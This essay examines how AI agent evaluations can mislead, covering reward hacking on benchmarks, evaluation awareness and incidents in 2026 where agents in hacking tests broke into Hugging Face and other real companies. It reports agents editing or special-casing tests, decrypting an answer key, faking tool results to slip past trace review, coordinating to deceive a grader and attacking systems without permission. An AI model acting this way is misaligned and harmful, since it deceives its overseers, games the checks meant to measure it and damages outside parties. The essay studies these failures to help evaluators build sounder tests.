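Even a complete record of commands can mislead. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) traced the correct values in agents' answers back through each run to see whether the agent had computed them, read them or typed them in. All five agent configurations it tested had passing runs with no traceable computation. However, an agent that makes up a number and has a short program print it appears to have computed it.

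Sediqin and colleagues trusted only 19 of 84 recorded passes, or 22.6%. Besides being honest, a trusted pass had to survive regrading, come with a truthful final report and fall in the same score band on five repeated runs. An honest but lucky pass would not qualify, so the figure does not estimate how many passes were honest.

When a model remembers an answer from training, the trace may show no sign of it. Human labellers found three Frontier Science traces in which the model had answered from memory without using a tool. HackDetect flagged none of them, and Shao and colleagues treat such runs as outside its scope. OpenAI could tell that GPT-5.2 was recalling a detail of Django only because this showed in the model's reasoning. Without such evidence, a remembered repair and one the model worked out can produce the same trace, and the evaluator has to change the task to tell them apart.

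## Planted shortcuts, impossible tasks and altered tasks

An evaluator can make a task impossible to pass honestly, so that every pass must come from a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by making the tests for a coding task contradict its instructions.

The tasks were 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and 349 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected value, so that a test might require 3 where the instructions imply 2. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original check and added another that required a different result. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

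GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected result. In one run, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text.

GPT-5 passed fewer of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks (54%) and only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Part of this difference may come from the tasks rather than cheating. Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench versions by running the official repair and an empty one, and dropped any task that either of them passed. But an honest repair that differs from the official one might still pass. In one of their examples, the task is to make an error message name a missing attribute instead of the property that asked for it, and the conflicting tests check for both names. A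 message that mentions both would pass, and a programmer might think it helpful. Bug reports are usually vaguer than programming puzzles, so they leave more room for honest repairs of this kind.

The original SWE-bench tasks can be solved honestly, and an agent that can do so has less reason to cheat. So the 76% also doesn't mean that GPT-5 cheated on three-quarters of the original tasks it passed.

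### How much the wording matters

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks with five tests each, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a function had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model made 120 runs:

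| Model | Runs with cheating (%) | Cheating runs that clearly explained the conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65 | 29 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 0 |

The instructions told the agent to follow the specification but also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, and no agent could do both. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. The original cheating rates therefore partly measure which of two incompatible instructions a model follows. Kimi K3 usually explained what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected, which seems more like a questionable decision than an attempt to deceive. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained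 the conflict.

In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone on problems with a faulty test. When single agents were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that were not told this and had not seen any teammate's work, 4 of 68 cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

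Strict instructions do not always work so well. The strictest of Zhong and colleagues' prompts cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but a similar prompt change cut it only from 66% to 54% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Letting the agent end the run by flagging the task for a person then reduced the SWE-bench rate to 9%, though this option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, reports that a prompt against cheating lowered Claude Mythos Preview's rate on impossible computer-use tasks from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. Like the rates in Dreadnode's prompt experiment, these apply to a model with a particular set of instructions, and an evaluator should report both the model and the instructions.

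### Leaks planted in the data

In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents can do the task honestly, but a planted shortcut earns a higher score. Each agent trains a program to predict a value from a table of 50 numerical features and tries to improve its score on a public test set. The researchers then score the same program on a hidden set where the shortcut doesn't work.

In one kind of task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a customer or a device, and the value to predict is

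y = β·x + b_e + noise.

The agent can learn the first term from the features x. The second term is a fixed offset for entity e, unrelated to the features. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so the agent can recover an entity's offset by averaging its known values. The hidden set contains only new entities, whose offsets nobody could know. In a second kind of task, the training data contains near-copies of the test rows. In a third, the labels are coin flips, so a program that doesn't cheat has an expected accuracy of no more than 50%.

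Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents and used two models to judge the results. The judges marked 57.1% of cases as reward hacking, the paper's term for exploiting such a flaw. The rate was 82.5% with shared entities, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips.

In half of the runs, the instructions also contained a rule against relying on leaks, duplicates or shared entities. This lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. In a further experiment, agents had to state whether each attempt was valid, and why, as they logged it. They exploited the flaw in 40 of 71 runs (56.3%), compared with 35 of 63 (55.6%) without this step. There is no sign here that reflection helps, although the samples are too small to rule out a reduction of up to about 16 points. A pilot had looked more promising, with cheating falling from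 two of three runs to none of three when agents were told to log their experiments.

The 57.1% includes both cheating in the ordinary sense and ordinary optimisation that happened to produce a program dependent on the flaw, because the judges were instructed to count both. Averaging a customer's past values is a sensible way to predict the next one, and agents that weren't given the added rule weren't told that the customers would change. The 54.0% is a better estimate of how often agents take a shortcut they have been told to avoid. The distinction doesn't matter for judging the score itself, because the public result is inflated either way.

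Rates were much lower in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems along with test files they could copy from or edit. On the 145 clear problems, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each hard-coded answers or altered the tests about 0.7% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so 2.1% of the time. The other nine problems were ambiguous because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, and at least one was almost impossible to pass honestly. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two, and each agent solved one or two honestly.

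Nine problems are too few to compare the agents, but the contrast with BAITBENCH makes sense. An agent that can write a correct program for a clear EvilGenie problem gets full marks, so cheating can't raise its score. In BAITBENCH's two prediction tasks, the shortcut scores higher than any honest method could.

### Tests that the agent cannot see

Gabor and colleagues also withheld up to 30% of each problem's tests, expecting that a program written to fit the visible tests would fail the hidden ones. In three cases, Claude Code wrote a program that passed both sets without solving the general problem. Hidden tests taken at random from the same collection tend to have the same gaps as the visible ones. A few programs that did attempt a general solution failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case.

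Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, made the hidden tests different in kind. Each of their 30 tasks asks for a whole system, such as a database or a compiler. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. The measure is

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

On the compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests by looking up the answers, but it passed none of the hidden tests. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, which was the table.

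A positive Δ does not always mean that the agent gamed the visible tests, although Zhao and colleagues treat it that way. In their own results, the honestly built compiler had a gap of 10 points. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it had separate code for each kind of query and failed when a query combined several kinds. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate, and that deliberate exploits were rare.

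Combined tests are also harder. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a test that uses ten features will pass only about 60% of the time, which produces a gap of 35 points without any shortcut. Δ measures how much the visible score overstates the quality of the program, but an evaluator has to read the program to find out why.

Making combined tests visible narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap on the compiler task by 25 points.

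### Changing the detail that decides the answer

Planted shortcuts measure what an agent tends to do, not whether a test is valid. OpenAI placed a second flag in the evaluation harness around some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48.2% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, although both faced the same weakness. An evaluator who tested only Astra might have concluded that the second flag was harmless, and the next model could have taken it.

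An evaluator can check whether a test requires the capability by altering the task so that the shortcut gives a wrong answer. Video tests do this with matched pairs, which are similar items with different correct answers, and agent tests can too. An agent that relies on familiar surface features will answer both items the same way and get one wrong.

The original and one-off versions of an ImpossibleBench task are close to such a pair, since they share the code and the bug report and differ in one expected value. An agent has followed the specification if it repairs the bug in the original and reports the contradiction in the one-off version, but if it passes both, it has followed the tests instead. Zhong and colleagues report the two results separately, but anyone with the individual runs could score them together.

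Chen and colleagues renamed the files and functions in SWE-bench projects. This makes the original repair harder to recall but leaves it correct, so the evaluator has to infer recall from a drop in the pass rate. Changing the required behaviour would be a stronger check, because an agent that reproduced the old repair would fail. Instructing the agent not to cheat is no substitute for either method. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model cheated on 38 of 200 security-related coding tasks, almost always by recalling the published fix, and that no prompt can prevent this.

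An evaluator can also replace old tasks with new ones of the same type. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, another test of exploiting known flaws, using flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original set and 39.0% on the new one, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's warning that earlier exposure to old flaws may inflate the original result.

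Astra's 61-point drop does not measure that inflation, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit and the scoring may differ. Socket describes the original score as a combination of several abilities shown over five attempts, while OpenAI describes the new result as the rate at which the model got its own code to run. The new set does separate the two models much better, since Astra succeeded about seven times as often as Sol.

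### A program with and without its flaw

A matched pair for a hacking test could be two versions of one program, one with a flaw and one with that flaw repaired. The agent receives each version in a separate run, isn't told which it has, and must either exploit a flaw or report that there is none. It gets credit for the pair only if it exploits the flawed version and reports no flaw in the repaired one.

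Suppose that the grader is weak and accepts a bare claim that a flaw exists. The table gives expected scores (%), and the last agent's results on the two versions are assumed to be independent:

| Agent | Flawed versions only | Both versions, scored singly | Scored as pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims a flaw | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Always reports no flaw | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Claims a flaw at random, half of the time | 50 | 50 | 25 |
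| Finds 60% of flaws and clears 90% of repaired programs | 60 | 75 | 54 |

On a test made up only of flawed programs, an agent that always reports a flaw gets a perfect score and beats an agent that can find flaws but sometimes misses one. Adding a repaired version of each program lowers the first agent's score to 50%, and giving credit only when an agent judges both versions correctly lowers it to zero. Random guessing still earns 25% under this pair scoring, the same as for a yes-or-no question about two videos.

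Requiring a working exploit would also reduce the first agent's score to zero, but the repaired version still helps when something other than the exploit can satisfy the grader. In the CVE-Bench run described earlier, GPT-4o flooded a server with random data until it stopped responding. The same flood would probably have stopped a repaired server. An agent that used it on every program would pass all the flawed versions and none of the pairs.

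An agent can still pass a paired test by remembering a published exploit, trying it on both versions, and seeing that it works on only one. To test whether an agent can find unknown flaws, the evaluator needs flaws that nobody has published.

A version number, a release note or an added safety check can also reveal which of the two versions is flawed. The evaluator can remove the labels and give the flawed version a harmless edit of similar size, so that a recent edit is no longer a clue.

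The answer "no flaw" may be wrong, because repairing one flaw leaves any others in place. During OpenAI's test on the recent flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. A grader that automatically failed any attack on a repaired program would penalise an agent for showing the skill being tested. The evaluator should have someone review such attacks, or limit the question to one kind of flaw in one part of the program.

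### Agents that recognise the set-up

An agent may notice that a task is artificial, because real programmers rarely have to reject the Panama palindrome. Snorkel AI (2026) looked for signs that models knew they were working on a benchmark, using 50 tasks from its Senior SWE-Bench. It found such signs in 49.0% of trials with Claude Fable 5, 16.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, 6.0% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.0% with GPT-5.5. A model may recognise a test without showing it, so the true rates could be higher.

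In Snorkel AI's examples, models that recognised the benchmark tended to look for an existing solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a model that used its knowledge of benchmarks to work out where to look. It reasoned that benchmarks copy a project as it stood before the repair, and that the repair might still be in the project's stored history.

An agent that recognises an evaluation may suspect that a planted shortcut is a trap and avoid it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions Astra's 0% result for this reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the evidence that the model recognises evaluations.

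Ozer and Nti's experiment suggests that some models cheat less when they expect to be watched. In half of the runs, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without this notice and 26 of 60 with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 97% to 75%. The notice made little or no difference to DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini. A low cheating rate in an obvious test may therefore overstate how well some models behave elsewhere.

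Altered tasks are less exposed to this problem, because an agent that recognises a pair of programs as a test still has to find the flaw to pass. It could still fail on purpose.

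## Comparing scores with performance outside the test

A test can have a sound grader and no known shortcut but still require less capability than it is claimed to measure. To check for this, an evaluator has to compare scores with results from outside the test, such as whether a real project would accept the agent's code or whether its experiments work in a laboratory.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

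SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. In a real project, maintainers also read each proposed change and decide whether to add it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, has compared the two standards twice. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not easily use as it stood, because of problems with its tests, formatting or general quality.

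In a larger comparison, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 bugs. According to The Decoder, the maintainers reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. METR also included the original human repairs. Because the projects had already accepted these repairs, any rejections would show how much maintainers' judgements vary. The figure of about half already allows for this variation.

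If maintainers would reject half of an agent's passing repairs, a score of 60% means that they would accept about 30% of its repairs at the first attempt. That estimate leaves out acceptable repairs that failed overly strict tests. OpenAI points out that programmers often wrote such tests to check one specific change.

METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on agents' abilities, because the agents submitted their work once, whereas a human programmer would revise it after hearing the maintainer's objections. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the rate depends partly on those two people's standards. The five models date from mid-2024 (the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet). Later agents may do better, so the rate should not be applied to them without a new review.

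### Virology on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Its designers wanted to test practical knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks, and many of the questions depend on pictures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for the 107 of 279 questions that are text-only.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used the VCT to measure how much AI helps people without biology training. Each question has between four and ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no others. With four statements, random guessing succeeds one time in sixteen. Experts, who could use any resources except AI and colleagues, scored 22.2%. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% when they could also use AI models, including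 OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across the study's eight benchmarks (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. The written tests relied on only ten people, who each answered many questions and alternated between working with and without AI. Even so, a rise from 5.1% to 27.7% is large, and a reader could easily conclude that AI had given novices an expert's practical skill.

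### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial run by the research group Active Site. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use AI and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

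The participants had to measure out liquids precisely, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus commonly used in laboratories, and measure RNA. They received goals and safety training, but no protocols and no instruction in using the equipment. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

The AI group began with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added during the last few weeks. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

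| What novices had to do | With AI (%) | Internet only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer VCT questions | 27.7 | 5.1 |
| Answer questions from a similar test on human pathogens | 41.3 | 10.4 |
| Grow cells in the laboratory | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| Complete all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 |

The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues and the last two from Hong and colleagues. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, which gives a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. There were signs of a smaller benefit, as people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled the tasks. It put the improvement on a typical task at 1.42 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

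The trial is closer to the real danger than a written test, but it is still a proxy because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a much larger effect would mean, and they associated a fivefold improvement in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

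### Why the two results differ

The models are an unlikely explanation, since both studies mainly used the leading models of mid-2025. The size of the trial is a better one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

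Forecasters had expected completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 95% interval for the observed result of 4 in 77 reaches only to about 13%, so a rate of 27% is very unlikely. But the ratio of the two forecast rates, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval for that ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence that few novices with mid-2025 models could do this work in eight weeks, but weak evidence that the models made no difference.

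Some of the AI group may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of struggling cells might have been the quickest way to get help. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, by 49.2% to 25.3% on one molecular biology test. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found a much larger gap. Models tested alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group.

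Poor use of the models can't be the whole explanation in biology, because the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study used them poorly and still improved a great deal on written tasks. In the laboratory, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests miss skills that people learn by watching and doing, such as keeping cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks, complicates Hong and colleagues' explanation. It looked at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, a step that requires reading sequences but no hands-on lab work.

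The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but it included anyone who requested the right pieces, even if they also requested several others, as many did. The notebooks showed that only 33 used the right pieces in their final attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was about 41% of those 29, rather than 21% of the original 56. However, the people who chose well may also have been better at bench work.

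Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had frequently given wrong advice even on a step that people can do at a desk, so a strong score on the VCT did not guarantee good advice. The written tests covered too little of the subject matter and also left out the handwork. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, so the trial's result may not hold for current models. However, correct advice on one step does not show that a novice could finish the rest.

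A shortcut in the written tests could add to the gap. Models can answer about half of the WMDP biology questions from the answer options alone. Giving models the VCT's statements without the questions would show whether the VCT contains similar clues. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found some questions from two other benchmarks posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those benchmarks.

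A trial could separate bad advice from a lack of practical skill by giving a third group a protocol that experts had already checked. If members of this group still failed, the obstacle would be the lab work. If most succeeded, the obstacle would be the quality of the advice or the participants' ability to get it.

### Hacking scores and new targets

The equivalent check for a hacking test would give the same agents a set of challenges and then a realistic network with defenders, or software with unpublished flaws. OpenAI's results on the old and new flaws in ExploitBench provide part of this check. Someone relying on the original scores would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to do nearly four-fifths as well as GPT-6 Astra on the new flaws, but it did only about one-seventh as well.

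The original scores ranked the two models correctly, but this is slight evidence because two models would be in the right order half the time by chance. With five models, a perfect match would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Both sets also consist mainly of known flaws in separate programs, so the comparison does not extend to whole networks.

Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test, which is direct evidence that it can find some. To estimate its success rate, an evaluator would also need to record how much software it searched and how many serious flaws other people later found in that software.

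### When a cautious test is good enough

A company deciding whether to release a model may need only a test that every dangerous model would pass, so that a failure is reassuring, even if the test score does not predict laboratory success. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers explains that companies could until recently use biology benchmarks in this way. Models scored below experts, which helped rule out serious risk. False alarms were tolerable because they led to extra safeguards.

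Speed is a good reason to keep such tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final assessment on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In Active Site's trial, the laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, and four people worked on the study for over a year. Cost is a weaker reason. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions.

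The argument depends on dangerous models rarely failing the cheap test. Active Site's trial provides no evidence about that because Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology benchmarks. Their results bear on what a high score means. To support the argument, researchers would have to run trials with models that score below the cut-off and find that they don't help people. If they tried ten such models and none helped, up to about 26% of similar models could still be helpful, at 95% confidence.

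In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues compared a quick test of a model with a more demanding one. In the more demanding test, people with limited training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, using either the model or ordinary internet search, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the model's own instructions reached an expert's level in all four areas, but they confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only in the radiological one.

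That pattern fits a signal that is more likely to give a false alarm than to miss a real improvement, with up to three false alarms in four areas. But the signal appeared in every area, so there was no area where it could have missed a real improvement. In addition, the outcome was a written plan, and nobody tested whether the plans would work.

"Worse than experts" may never have been a safe cut-off, for two reasons. First, novices with the internet scored only 5.1% on the VCT, so a model scoring 15% would be well below the experts' 22.2% but could still help a novice a lot. Second, testing a model alone can understate what a person could achieve with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 27.8% with AI, while the best model alone scored 21.1%.

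Leading models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. A test that every new model passes can no longer rule out a capability, however cautious the test is. METR's commentary proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use between trials. Companies could then strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial found a problem. That would not work for a model whose weights are public, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

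A trial that finds no effect also isn't enough reason to dismiss a worrying benchmark score. People may learn to use a model better after the trial ends, and other developers may build tools that make it more useful. The commentary therefore treats trials as one source of evidence among several, and says that researchers don't yet know whether trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

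## Models that left the test to get the answer

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. They were trying to cheat on the test, which is a reason to throw out their results. But the break-in also showed that they could attack a real company, which is the ability evaluators run hacking tests to measure.

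### The attack on Hugging Face

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to obtain a flag by exploiting a known flaw in a target program. The instructions named the one flaw the agent could use and said it would fail if it used any other method. The agents ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access but could download software packages from a server inside OpenAI. The company had switched off filters that normally block hacking, as AISI did in its own tests.

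Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 states that no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 30% to 40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. If both figures are right, models have given correct answers to at least about 70 tasks that they could not have solved as intended.

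Wijk and Cotra, of the research organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI models to read this material, and warn that the models made errors. About 1,200 agents had used the package server to leave messages for one another. A flag has to be random to be practically impossible to guess, but ExploitGym's flags were not. Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates them and could produce the right one for any task.

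The agents expected a grader to read their traces and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have scored 100% by submitting the flags they had worked out, even though all models together have answered only 78% of the test.

Instead, the agents spent days trying to learn about this imagined grader and deceive it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login details that people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 parts of the live system that processes datasets, gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

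In its first public statement, OpenAI said the models had looked for secret information they could use to cheat. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the grader, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If the classifications are roughly right, keeping the solutions somewhere safer would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

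Many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the test ended their runs, so they may never have submitted an answer. The incident shows that agents could have passed without the skill, but not how much any score rose.

Faked tool results also weaken trace review as a safeguard. Agents faked them in at least 96 of the transcripts, all in small trials of the technique. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors read a different record from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. An evaluator who relies on traces has to record them somewhere the agent cannot reach, for the same reason that the grader should be kept there.

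### Claude and the BrowseComp answer key

BrowseComp tests how well agents can research questions on the web. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key. This took skill, but it did not require piecing together an answer from web pages.

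Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model shows two ways of correcting the score. When Claude worked as a single agent, an improved check found three more answers obtained by unintended routes. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version with several agents, the check found 11 such answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Claude still got 8 right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

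Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the second score by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24. As when models repeated Cybench runs under instructions not to cheat, taking an unintended route to an answer did not mean the model couldn't find it honestly. The corrections don't separate decrypting the key from simpler leaks, so they don't show how often Claude decrypted it.

### Four break-ins during tests of Claude

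After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. All four tests came from the same outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts did not say which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

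In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and did so in four separate runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install their software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

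Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In a September assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this and concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

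The strongest support for the change comes from an experiment in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring because that model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it.

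### Whether to discard the run

OpenAI says ExploitGym should measure whether a model can exploit the flaw itself, not whether it can get the answer some other way. By that standard, an evaluator should discard any run that took its flag from somewhere else. Keeping such runs would also make models hard to compare, since a model tested in a leaky sandbox would outscore an equally skilled one in a sealed sandbox. When hundreds of agents share their discoveries, the evaluator can't credit the result to any one of them.

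The argument for counting these runs is that ExploitGym matters only as a sign of what a model could do to real systems, and an attack on a live company is more direct evidence of that than any score. In its report, OpenAI calls the abilities the agents demonstrated "a critical shift in the security landscape". The runs may also support a part of the claim that the test does not cover. OpenAI describes ExploitGym as a test of discovering and exploiting flaws, but the instructions tell the agent which flaw to use. To escape their sandboxes, the agents had to discover flaws that nobody had reported.

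Some break-ins reveal more new skill than others. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that the attack required no more hacking ability than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already known to have. Anthropic says that in the three cases it described in July, Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not exploit complex flaws. Those cases are strong evidence that the models would attack a real system without permission, though only weak evidence of unusual skill.

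The two positions conflict only if each run can have just one result. If an agent calculated or stole the flag, the run should not count as evidence that the agent can exploit a given flaw, but it should count when a company assesses what the model might do and decides how securely to contain it.

### Recording two results

An evaluator can record one result for the capability claim and another for the agent's behaviour:

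| Run | Result for the claim | Result for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| An agent works out its ExploitGym flag and submits it | Invalid; repeat with random flags | Broke the stated rule, without harm to outsiders |
| An agent joins the attack on Hugging Face | No evidence of the named skill | Attacked a real company with help from hundreds of others |
| Claude decrypts the BrowseComp key | Invalid; repeat with the key blocked | Recognised the test and took the answers |
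| Opus 4.7 attacks the company with the same name | No evidence of the named skill | Continued after recognising that the company was real |

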